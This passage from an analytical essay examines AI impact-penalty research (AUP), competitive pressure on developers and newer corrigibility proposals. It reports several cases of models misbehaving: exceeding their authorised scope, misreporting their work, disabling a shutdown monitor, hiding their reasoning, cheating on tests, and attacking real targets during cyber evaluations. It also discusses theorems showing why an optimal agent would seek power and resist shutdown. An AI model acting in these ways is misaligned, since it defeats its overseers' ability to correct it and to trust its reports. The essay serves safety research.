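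This would mean a developer choosing a higher λ than its own evidence seems to require, especially when it has many rivals. A developer that cares about the common good has a reason to do this, but the fear of losing customers would discourage a company from it. This reply therefore addresses the curse much better than competition.

Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that the historical record doesn't support the worry, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. But Bostrom and colleagues also note that the problem is more serious when a step is irreversible. We have no record of people deploying agents powerful enough to cause a permanent catastrophe, so a good record with ordinary unilateral decisions is weak reassurance.

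Competition matters less if limiting an agent's impact barely reduces its usefulness. Turner said on AXRP that one of AUP's three best properties was that its agents could still complete their tasks, at least in the settings tested. A company selling office assistants might lose little by penalising side effects, because its customers rarely want the assistant to have large effects on the world. The argument that competition will deter developers from using low-impact agents therefore applies mainly to large projects that such agents would decline.

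Customers may also prefer restrained agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents staying within authorised scope more reliably as an improvement over the previous model. OpenAI advertised a later version as making slides and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thinks responsible practices can spread through the market. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the method but worried that candidates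 might name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

This reply works for an agent that deletes a customer's files without permission, because the customer suffers the damage. It is weaker when the customer wants a large effect and other people bear the risk. For example, a customer who wants an agent to take over a whole market won't pay extra for one that refuses to do so.

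Rules could remove the advantage of being less careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, recommended deferring to laws or customs that prevent unilateral action. People could still disagree with the group as long as they complied. If a law set the same minimum λ for every developer, no customer could legally switch to a less constrained agent.

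A voluntary agreement is more fragile. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the curse also works in reverse, since one country can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If an agreement needs all five developers to sign and each independently has a 90% chance of signing, it succeeds only 59% of the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation instead. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he considered voluntary measures insufficient and wanted US federal law to require testing and let a regulator block the release of models that proved too dangerous. Such a law would deal with competition among American companies but wouldn't by itself bind developers elsewhere.

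### Is the race worse for impact measures?

Most of this argument would apply to any safety method that delays a system or makes it less useful. A company can skip a month of testing as easily as it can lower λ, and no method protects people from a developer that doesn't use it. But competition does seem to be a bigger problem for impact measures in a few ways.

Most importantly, an impact penalty limits something developers want to sell. Monitoring costs money, but a monitored agent can still take on a large project, whereas an impact penalty may rule the project out. As agents become able to do larger and more valuable things, a developer that keeps the penalty is likely to forgo more income and be more tempted to weaken it.

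Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a developer had weakened it. The value of λ means nothing without the rest of the formula, which is why nobody can compare AUP's gridworld and SafeLife settings directly. A developer could even keep λ at an agreed value and multiply the task reward by ten:

$$10R-\lambda I = 10\left(R-\frac{\lambda}{10}I\right)$$

Suppose an agent maximizes $R - \lambda I$, where $R$ is the task reward, $I$ is the measured impact and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the impact penalty. Multiplying $R$ by ten leads the agent to make the same choices as if the developer had divided $\lambda$ by ten. A regulator would therefore have to inspect the whole objective or test what the agent does. It is much easier to check whether a company submitted a model for an outside test before releasing it.

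A low-impact agent also gives its developer little protection against a rival's unrestrained agent, because stopping the rival's agent might require a large impact. A method that made a powerful agent safe without limiting its effects would let a careful developer compete and defend itself.

One advantage of the adjustable penalty is that a company that would reject a strict limit might accept a weak penalty. A weak penalty can still prevent accidents that are easy to avoid, as in the invented crate example. It helps with the modest aim of preventing breakages, but it might do nothing to stop a very capable agent from causing a catastrophe.

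### What developers did in 2026

The main decisions AI companies made in 2026 are some evidence of whether companies will show restraint when it puts them at a disadvantage and their rivals are close behind, although none involved an impact measure.

The clearest case in favour is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved on 28 September, the day before its developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks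 without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from becoming lazy when it meets an obstacle. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra had improved on laziness. OpenAI therefore held back a more persistent product because it overstepped its authority. Turner expected competition to discourage this kind of choice.

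However, staying within scope is different from having low impact. An agent with permission to rebuild a company's entire network can change a great deal without exceeding its authority, while opening one file without permission might change almost nothing.

The sacrifice was also brief, as Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, during what it called a heated battle with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's safety assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. These results don't show whether GPT-6.2 was better or worse than the shelved model, but they show that OpenAI was willing to release a model that had become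 worse in a closely related area.

OpenAI accepted a different restriction on training. It stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard reports that the company intends to train these models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate, and that it spent a vast amount of computing power testing its defences. OpenAI seems willing to accept considerable overhead, at least after an embarrassing incident.

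Anthropic's conduct provides evidence for both sides. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This supports Turner more strongly than OpenAI's shelved release counts against him. Anthropic gave up the part of its pledge that applied even when a rival was close, and a limit on impact would have to hold in that same situation.

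In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress on safety by January was unsatisfactory. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, but smaller-scale research continued. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also planned a policy on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027.

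A delay of several weeks is a real disadvantage in a market like this, and Anthropic chose it though no binding rule required it. But a company can make up for a delay, whereas a low-impact agent would keep declining valuable projects for as long as the limit applied.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These would cap ability rather than impact, but they come closer to a shared limit on impact than anything either company had done alone. If one body set the limit for everyone, the unilateralist's curse would no longer apply. In the earlier table, with a safe range of a factor of 9, this would lower the chance of going too far from 11% to 2%, if the body is as careful as a single developer and every developer obeys it.

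## Why did researchers leave the agenda?

Most work on impact measures dates from 2018 to 2020. It then slowed sharply, and by 2026 few researchers were still developing them. Turner and Krakovna, who developed the two main measures, both stopped working on them. Turner has given several reasons over the years. Some count against impact measures, while others reflect only a change in his interests.

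### When the work slowed

The LessWrong forum's *Impact Regularization* page gives a rough count of posts about penalising AI systems for their effects. In August 2026 it listed 56 posts, 36 of them from 2019 and 2020.

| Year | Forum posts | Main papers and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | First academic paper on low-impact AI |
| 2018 | 5 | Relative reachability |
| 2019 | 18 | AUP in gridworlds, SafeLife |
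| 2020 | 18 | AUP in SafeLife, future tasks |
| 2021 | 4 | Paper on unsolved challenges |
| 2022 | 1 | A distance-based penalty |
| 2023 | 3 | Review of the field |
| 2024–2026 | 6 | A few papers that reuse parts of AUP |

Forum members choose the posts on the page. They included a general review of AI alignment but left out Armstrong's 2012 post, which started the subject. Turner alone wrote 14 of the 36 posts from 2019 and 2020, many of them parts of one series. Even without those 14, the total falls from 22 to 5 in the next two years. Only one of the 18 posts from 2020 appeared after July, so the drop came earlier than the yearly figures show. The five posts from 2025 aren't much of a revival, since three of them scored 1 or lower in readers' votes.

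Academic papers follow a similar pattern. Lindner and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on side effects in 2021, and 11 of them were from 2018 to 2020. In March 2023, Naiff and Goel described only one impact measure from after 2020, which Charlie Griffin and colleagues had proposed in 2022. It charges the agent for moving away from the baseline and refunds it for moving back. If $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline after $t$ steps and γ is the discount factor, the charges over $T$ steps add up to

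$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\, d_{t+1}-d_t\right)=\gamma^T d_T-d_0$$

All the distances in between cancel. An agent that starts at the baseline ($d_0 = 0$) is therefore penalized only for the state it leaves at the end, and can open a door without penalty if it closes the door again. With the inaction baseline, it could also avoid a penalty for curing a patient by killing the patient afterwards, so the new measure did not resolve the old dilemma about offsetting.

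### Doubts in 2019

Some people expected little from impact measures even while interest was growing. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report lists a $30,000 grant for Turner's doctoral research. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of AI alignment. A variety of other researchers he had talked to agreed.

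Habryka backed Turner for the way he worked, which included reviewing mathematics textbooks in public, starting on his own ideas early and asking for criticism. But he worried that the grant might draw attention away from better approaches and introduce "dubious philosophical assumptions" into the field. He thought he would have recommended less money, or none, if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about impact measures.

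This is weak evidence that the approach fails. Habryka didn't say which core problems or assumptions he had in mind, and he admitted that he hadn't studied the field closely enough to put much weight on his own view. But the doubts came more than a year before the work slowed. In April 2019, Turner quoted Habryka's note on the forum and asked for the best reasons to be pessimistic.

### From impact to power

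Turner's interests started to shift because AUP had worked better than he could explain. He said on AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he could not formally explain why random goals protected things the designers cared about. He wrote his next major paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, to find an explanation. Shah, who had criticised AUP, was a co-author.

A fork in a road illustrates the idea behind the theorems. Suppose the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If a goal assigns each of the four states a random value, the best one is on the right three times out of four. An agent that pursues its goal perfectly will therefore go right for most goals. Being switched off is like the left path because it leaves the agent with one outcome, while staying on keeps many outcomes open.

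Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, spent May 2021 studying Turner's research, which he had assumed was mainly about impact measures. In *Alex Turner’s Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* (2021), he reported finding the work on power-seeking more exciting. He still thought AUP was valuable as deconfusion, but less relevant to his own research. He didn't point to any flaw in AUP, so his reaction shows only which work interested him more.

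### Turner's reasons in 2021

By September 2021, Turner was less excited about using an impact measure to get good results from a very powerful AI. On the podcast AXRP, he distinguished this from the practical aim of building robots that don't break things. He cited competition between developers and gave two technical reasons.

One reason was inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may not pursue the goal its designers gave it. Suppose an impact measure penalises a robot for breaking things, and everything breakable in its training rooms is made of glass. The robot might learn to avoid shiny objects, then knock over a clay pot in a new house. A better impact measure wouldn't help, because this one already penalises breaking the pot. This is a good reason not to rely on an impact measure alone. But the same problem can affect any method that trains a system by rewarding it, so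 it doesn't make impact measures worse than other ways of designing a reward.

Turner also distrusted objective maximisation, in which an AI considers the outcomes it could bring about, scores each one by a rule and picks the best. He thought nearly all rules would make a powerful AI pick a catastrophic outcome. He also doubted that objective maximisation was a good description of how people pursue their goals. AUP has the same problem, since its penalty is part of the rule. If the penalty has a gap, such as the one Armstrong exploited with his subagent, a strong maximiser is likely to find it.

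This is a serious argument that the approach fails at the ambitious aim. However, Turner said the argument relied on his power-seeking theorems, and he later became unsure how much they apply to real systems. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper presenting them, because it might mislead people into thinking that perfectly optimal agents are a practical guide to what training produces.

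### "Pointless for AGI alignment"

Turner was harshest in 2022, when he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He still thought it was cool that preserving one random objective could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment, but he wished he had stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

Most of Turner's explanation was about his own habits. In the summer of 2019, Filan recommended that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, but Turner didn't feel ready. He kept working on problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good. He also worried about upvotes and about being criticized.

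Then, in early 2022, the researcher Quintin Pope brought Turner a new theory of alignment, based on how people come to have their values. Turner gave it about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution. As he grew more hopeful about it, he felt worse about the older approaches, including AUP. But he noticed that his new understanding hadn't given him any specific objection to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to the old ideas to avoid admitting how confused he was, and could let go once he had another reason for hope.

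By his own account, Turner lost confidence in AUP before he had an argument against it. His criticism of his working habits is believable, and other researchers might learn from it, but even if he worked on the problem for bad reasons, it may still be worth working on.

Krakovna replied that she agreed impact measures were "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)", and that she had moved on too. Her agreement carries some weight because she had developed the main alternative to AUP, but she didn't say what had changed her mind.

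Krakovna did disagree with Turner about the value of his work on power-seeking. He asked her to imagine someone writing, years later, that alignment might not have been solved without it. He said this sounded unlikely, though he conceded that this kind of test can make good research look unimportant. Krakovna found the scenario plausible because researchers might use his definitions to build systems with no incentive to seek power. She had also often referred DeepMind colleagues to his paper to explain why AI systems with different goals might pursue some of the same subgoals.

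### What reward does in training

Turner soon made a more specific argument in *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July 2022. He argued that people had misunderstood what reward does to an AI system. Many assumed that a smart enough system would try to get as much reward as possible. Turner had believed this himself throughout his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

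His alternative starts from how training works. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to tidy up:

1. The robot sees a can on the floor, picks it up and drops it in a bin.
2. The person presses a button that registers a reward.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the robot's neural network so that it's more likely to do the same thing in similar situations.
4. After many repetitions, the robot is good at spotting rubbish and strongly inclined to put it in the bin.

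Suppose the robot works out that the button causes these adjustments. Turner saw no reason why it would seize the button and press it all day, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not the button. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it over and over would make the robot care about buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

Turner argued that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that comes along with the reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in the room, for example, training also selects for systems that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic success but produced people who care about many other things.

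Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner didn't think these theorems applied to real systems, because they need conditions that the real world doesn't meet. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

This matters for AUP because the method edits the reward, and its theory describes what an agent would do if it maximised the edited version. The buffering theorem and the debate over equation 5 both assume that the agent picks the highest-scoring plan. If training doesn't produce an agent like that, designers can't use these results to predict how a trained system will behave. Turner advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise, and to work on how training can build good ways of thinking.

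But an impact penalty can still be useful as a training signal. In the crate example, both routes to the goal earn almost the same reward without a penalty. With the penalty, the careless route scores about 0.13 and the careful one about 0.29. An algorithm that compares each attempt's score with the average of the two, 0.21, makes the agent more likely to take the careful route next time. This works whether or not the agent cares about its score. It remains uncertain whether the agent has learned to protect crates in general or just to push things to the right.

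The SafeLife experiments fit this view. Turner and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, one of the algorithms his argument covers, and the penalty made the agents more careful even though they were far from perfect maximisers. His argument therefore removes much of the theoretical support for the ambitious aim but does little to weaken the modest one, which rests on experiments.

The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. In September 2023, Turner added a note that the post is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a model of its environment. Some agents instead score each available action and take the best one. The planning agents in the gridworlds did this, as does the system with a self-adjusting penalty that Overman and Bayati built for language-model agents in 2026. These systems maximise the penalised score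 over the actions they consider, so the older worries about maximisers still apply to them.

One critic objected that reward is the target for language models, because models such as Claude have learned to cheat on their tasks. Turner answered that cheating on a task isn't the same as seeking reward for its own sake. A model might earn reward in an unintended way by writing the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. A model that sought reward itself would tamper with the reward signal, but Claude almost never did so in an Anthropic experiment that gave it the chance. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

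His answer is reasonable, but a model that can cheat on a coding test could cheat on an impact penalty in the same way, whatever its motives.

### Language models and the vase

When Turner looked back on the work again in October 2024, the uses he had once imagined for impact measures seemed "quaint" to him. He had expected the path to AGI to be longer and to involve real-world robotics and agents that learned by competing in simulated games. Instead, AI systems learned language and concepts that people share. He found it hard to imagine a robot that ran on a language model, understood that its owner wanted a clean room, and still smashed vases to finish as quickly as possible.

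In the original vase problem, the agent's only information about what people want is the reward its designer wrote. A language model is trained on many descriptions of how people live before anyone gives it a task, so it can already predict that people want to keep their vases.

Turner thought a robot like this could still break vases by accident if it misjudged the effects of its actions. An impact penalty probably wouldn't prevent this, because a robot that estimates its impact from its own predictions will expect no penalty if it expects the vase to be fine.

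However, a system can know what people want and still exceed its limits, as with OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Turner's point is convincing for a robot that breaks things because it doesn't know any better, but less so for a capable agent that understands its instructions and oversteps them to get a job done.

Language models also gave researchers another way to define impact. Naiff and Goel suggested that debates over definitions may have held the field back, since every definition turned out to have shortcomings. They proposed training a model on people's ratings of how much impact various outcomes have, so that it would learn a rough idea of impact without a formula. They saw ChatGPT as an early example of a similar approach. Its designers wanted it to be informative, and treated other abilities, such as acting as a romantic partner, as side effects. When a user asks it to do one of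 these other things, ChatGPT responds that it isn't designed for such conversations, which is its equivalent of taking no action. But users have found many ways around these limits, and Naiff and Goel warned that a model might also learn to manipulate a check for low impact.

If a model can learn what people consider a big deal, there is less need for a measure that uses no information about human values. This counts against the original formulas, at least for modest uses, because an easier method may do the same job. But it probably isn't why the work slowed, because the number of forum posts had already dropped by the second half of 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

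### What researchers did next

Turner spent most of 2022, beginning before he finished his doctorate, developing Pope's ideas into a theory of how training gives people and AI systems their values. At the end of that year he switched to experiments because he wanted to have a concrete effect while AI was moving quickly. He was also tired of arguing on LessWrong, and Critch had persuaded him that arguing on the internet wasn't very productive. In 2023 he worked on steering language models by changing the numbers inside them as they run, and he then joined Google DeepMind. His reasons for switching applied to theory in general and don't show anything wrong with AUP.

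Armstrong's last posts on LessWrong's list are from July 2020. He then worked on what he calls model splintering, which happens when an AI's picture of the world changes and its old concepts no longer fit. Naiff and Goel illustrate the problem with a person who loses their religious faith and no longer thinks that private blasphemy has a large impact. An AI that learned more physics might change its idea of low impact just as much. In 2021 Armstrong wrote about whether alignment has to go through human values, using the example of the AI that unbalances the Earth's orbit. His choice of topics suggests he had come to doubt that anyone could define impact without referring to values, but this is an inference, and he may have just found the new problem more interesting.

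Funding and fashion are also possible explanations, but there is little evidence for either. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner a grant even though the manager who recommended it expected little from his topic. The grant was only about 3% of that round, so it doesn't show how easily others could get funding. As for fashion, Turner admitted worrying about what other researchers thought of him, but he didn't say this made him change topics.

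The field's small size is a better explanation. Most of the well-known work came from Armstrong, Krakovna, Turner and their co-authors. A field that small can look abandoned after a few people change topics, even if nobody has shown that its main idea is wrong.

Researchers left many problems open. An agent that estimates its own impact has a reason to corrupt its predictions, because it can pursue its task without penalty if it predicts that its plan is harmless. Naiff and Goel considered this problem as important as choosing a baseline or a measure, but knew of very little research on it. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that AUP assumes the agent does nothing after its next action, so when a robot is about to jump, AUP ignores its plan to land safely. They suggested assuming instead that the agent continues with its current policy. Despite listing problems like these, they called impact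 measures a promising idea.

The strongest evidence against the ambitious aim came from technical objections, such as Armstrong's subagent and Shah's argument that a penalty on the agent's own reward is all or nothing. Turner and Krakovna mentioned neither in their 2022 exchange. Both were public by 2020, when the work slowed, so they may have discouraged people who never gave a reason for leaving. But the objections apply to particular formulas, and neither shows that a penalty can't stop an ordinary robot or software agent from causing damage.

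## What is still worth pursuing?

An impact measure that can't restrain a superintelligent agent might still be useful for more modest purposes. Barnett's four uses are good candidates because each can succeed even if the others fail. Research on impact might clarify concepts, limit the influence of an AI built for one task, keep an AI cautious while it is still learning its goal, or make testing safer. Turner later suggested a variation in which an agent uses the measure to decide when to ask for permission. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns that idea.

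### Clearer concepts

While he was still working on AUP, Turner wrote that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He valued the research mainly as deconfusion. For example, he thought people were confused when they used animals to predict whether AI systems would seek power. Some argued that AI wouldn't because chimpanzees don't try to take over the world, while others argued that it would because intelligent animals gain resources and thrive. Turner objected that animals don't pursue their goals optimally and that evolution has narrowed the range of goals they have.

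His theory of power grew out of AUP. Averaging attainable utility over a whole distribution of goals, instead of a few random ones, gives a measure of how well placed the agent is in general:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if its goal were $R$, $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of goals, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

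If each final state in the earlier fork-in-the-road example has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent on the left path has a power of 0.5, the average value of one state. On the right path it has a power of 0.75, the average value of the best of three states.

According to the main theorem, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open in environments with certain symmetries. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run tends to head for the larger set of possible final states. These symmetries exist in many environments where something can shut down or destroy the agent. The fork is symmetric because swapping the values of two final states gives another equally valid goal. Of the 24 ways to rank the four states, 6 put the left one first. Swapping the left state's value with that of each right state in turn converts those 6 rankings into 18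 that favour going right.

In 2022, Krakovna defended this work as a possible guide to designing systems that don't seek power. By October 2024, Turner felt conflicted about it. He was proud of proving 281 theorems in his thesis and thought the definitions captured something meaningful, but the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, an assumption he no longer accepted. He had the same complaint about a 2022 follow-up that extends the result beyond perfect optimisers.

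The theorem shows that an optimal agent wouldn't need an unusual goal to resist being shut down. But it doesn't establish how likely a language model is to resist, because training doesn't draw a model's goals at random. Barnett also acknowledged that almost any research can be said to reduce confusion, so this benefit alone doesn't make research on impact a priority.

Correctly predicting how trained agents behave would be a convincing success. For example, researchers could calculate power scores for the options in a new environment, then check whether the scores are better than an informed guess at predicting which trained agents will resist shutdown. AUP already meets a lower standard, because people designing safer agents in 2025 and 2026 still found the concept useful.

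### One safeguard among several

Barnett thought an impact measure might limit an oracle or an AI built for a single task. He doubted that the single-task AI could compete with rivals that had no impact penalty.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gave low impact a smaller role. He wanted an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

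1. **Deference.** The agent waits for human approval instead of acting alone or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It doesn't change the probability that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** Everything it tells people is true.
4. **Low impact.** It avoids an AUP penalty, calculated from its beliefs because it can't observe everything.
5. **The task.** It does its job as well as the other four allow.

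The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Nayebi sets the weights so far apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure higher on the list. If the task score lies between $-B$ and $B$, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest penalty above zero that an action can incur, the weight on impact ($\alpha_4$) and the weight on the task ($\alpha_5$) must satisfy

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

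If $B$ is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.01, impact must count more than 200 times as much as the task.

This removes the need to search for the right λ, but it also removes the trade-off between reward and impact that λ controlled. Nayebi's agent won't take a penalized action, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. His theorem counts any step with an impact penalty as a failure, even if a person approved it. The proof assumes that the agent always has an option with zero penalty, which is reasonable for an oracle choosing what to say but much less so for an agent that cooks.

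How useful the agent is therefore depends on the auxiliary goals. The agent can break any number of eggs if those goals cover only the off-switch and the power supply, but it can't make breakfast if they cover the contents of the kitchen.

Nayebi proved that every optimal agent making a single decision will wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. If the agent's learned scores or its planning are imperfect, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to those errors.

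The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. Raising the weights is enough only if the discount factor is below a threshold of at most 1/3, so a reward three steps away counts for less than 1/27 as much as an immediate one. AUP's gridworld agents used a discount factor of 0.996. For more far-sighted agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps. With a discount factor of 1/3 and ten steps, it multiplies the errors by about 29,500, so even small errors can make the bound meaningless.

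Nayebi requires the agent to copy the same five scores into any agent it creates. This would block Armstrong's subagent construction if the agent has no other way to build a helper. Nayebi also proved that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the rewritten agent will ever misbehave. People can still check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

The most serious practical problem is that the agent waits for approval at every step. A job with 500 steps needs 500 decisions from a person. Nayebi's guarantee that the agent does more good than harm holds only if that person refuses whenever shutting the agent down would be better. He gives an example of a perfectly corrigible agent that does harm because its overseer always says yes.

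Real users resemble that overseer. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

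Researchers could test whether the low-impact term is worth including by training two agents with Nayebi's other four scores and adding the impact term to only one. The term is worth keeping if the agent trained with it causes clearly fewer side effects and completes nearly as many tasks. If approval and a working off-switch already prevent the same accidents, the designer can leave the term out.

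### An agent that is still learning its goal

Barnett also imagined an AI that starts out knowing little about what people want. At first it does the laundry and the dishes under a strict impact penalty. As it learns more about human values, its designers relax the penalty, until it can run a company. He didn't expect this to happen in quite this way, but the penalty's purpose in the story is to limit the damage while the goal may still be wrong.

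Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tried to keep such mistakes correctable without limiting impact. In his example, an agent wants to reach a target tile but has to cross a tile where it may be asked to shut down. It can refuse the request, or take a detour to press a button that prevents requests. Penalising refusal makes the agent press the button, while rewarding it for shutting down makes it wait on the tile until it gets a request.

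Hudson's solution first lets the agent refuse any request for free, so that it never gains from a costly detour. It then pays the agent for each action as though it had refused, even if it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1]$$

In this formula, $a_0$ means taking action $a$ while refusing changes, and $a_1$ means taking the same action while accepting them. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total reward expected under the original goal $G$ after refusing, and $\delta$ is the bonus. The agent receives this reward before it carries out the action and cares about nothing that happens later, so it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

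Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, and the agent has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the direct route. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

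The agent's best choice is now to go directly to the target and accept shutdown. Hudson proved that this works for nearly any goal, and that the agent performs as well as before until somebody asks it to change. His proof of equal performance assumes an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. He also noted that interfering with the shutdown channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no strict reason to leave the channel alone.

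This allows much better task performance than Nayebi's ranking, but an agent can accept correction and still behave badly. In Hudson's test on language models, the only way to pass a set of coding tests was to cheat, and a monitor would shut the model down if its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. When the instructions described the transformed goal, models disabled the monitor in 1% of runs, down from 73% under the original goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost zero. But the models still cheated about 92% of the time, compared with 87% under the original goal.

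The models behaved as Hudson intended, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged and only stops the agent from resisting correction. He acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone can correct it, and he suggests using work on cautious agents, including Turner's, to fill this gap. The two methods complement each other well because Hudson's keeps an error correctable, while an impact penalty could keep it small until people notice it.

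Researchers could test Barnett's idea directly by giving agents a deliberately faulty goal and correcting it after a fixed time. All the agents would accept the correction, but only some would have an impact penalty. The idea works if the penalised agents do much less irreversible damage before the correction and learn the right goal almost as quickly. Learning speed matters because an agent that does very little may not give people enough evidence that its goal is wrong.

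### Safer testing

Barnett thought an impact penalty could still be useful if applied only during training and testing, when a model's goals may be wrong and nobody has checked them. He acknowledged in 2019 that it may be hard to see at first how an AI could be dangerous at that stage.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had documented 19 cases of models trying to compromise real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, though the researchers traced them all to a few connected behaviours. The technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says the tests ran over four days in July and included 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

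It was also unclear how far the models recognised that they were acting against real people. This is a problem for an impact penalty that depends on the model's own predictions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may predict that its actions will affect nobody, and so expect no penalty.

Closing off the test environment avoids this problem, because a model with no outside connection can't reach anyone, whatever it believes. Developers have mostly chosen that approach. OpenAI limits internet access, and Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Anthropic now checks that its test environments are sealed and uses monitoring that can intervene in real time. Isolation should come first, but an additional safeguard would be welcome because models have escaped from test environments before.

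A penalty could also defeat the purpose of a test. Evaluators want to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, and the test may understate what a model trained to avoid large effects can do. To show that a penalty helps, evaluators would need to run the same tests in a realistic simulation with and without the penalty. With it, the model should take far fewer actions outside the test's scope and still solve as many challenges within that scope. At present, testing is the least convincing of Barnett's uses.

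### Knowing when to ask

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he would like AI agents to check with him before taking high-impact actions, and that AUP might help train them to do this. He suggested using value heads, which are extra outputs that predict how much reward a language model will collect. A system with a value head for each of several auxiliary goals could compare a proposed action with doing nothing, as AUP does, and check with the user before acting if the difference is large.

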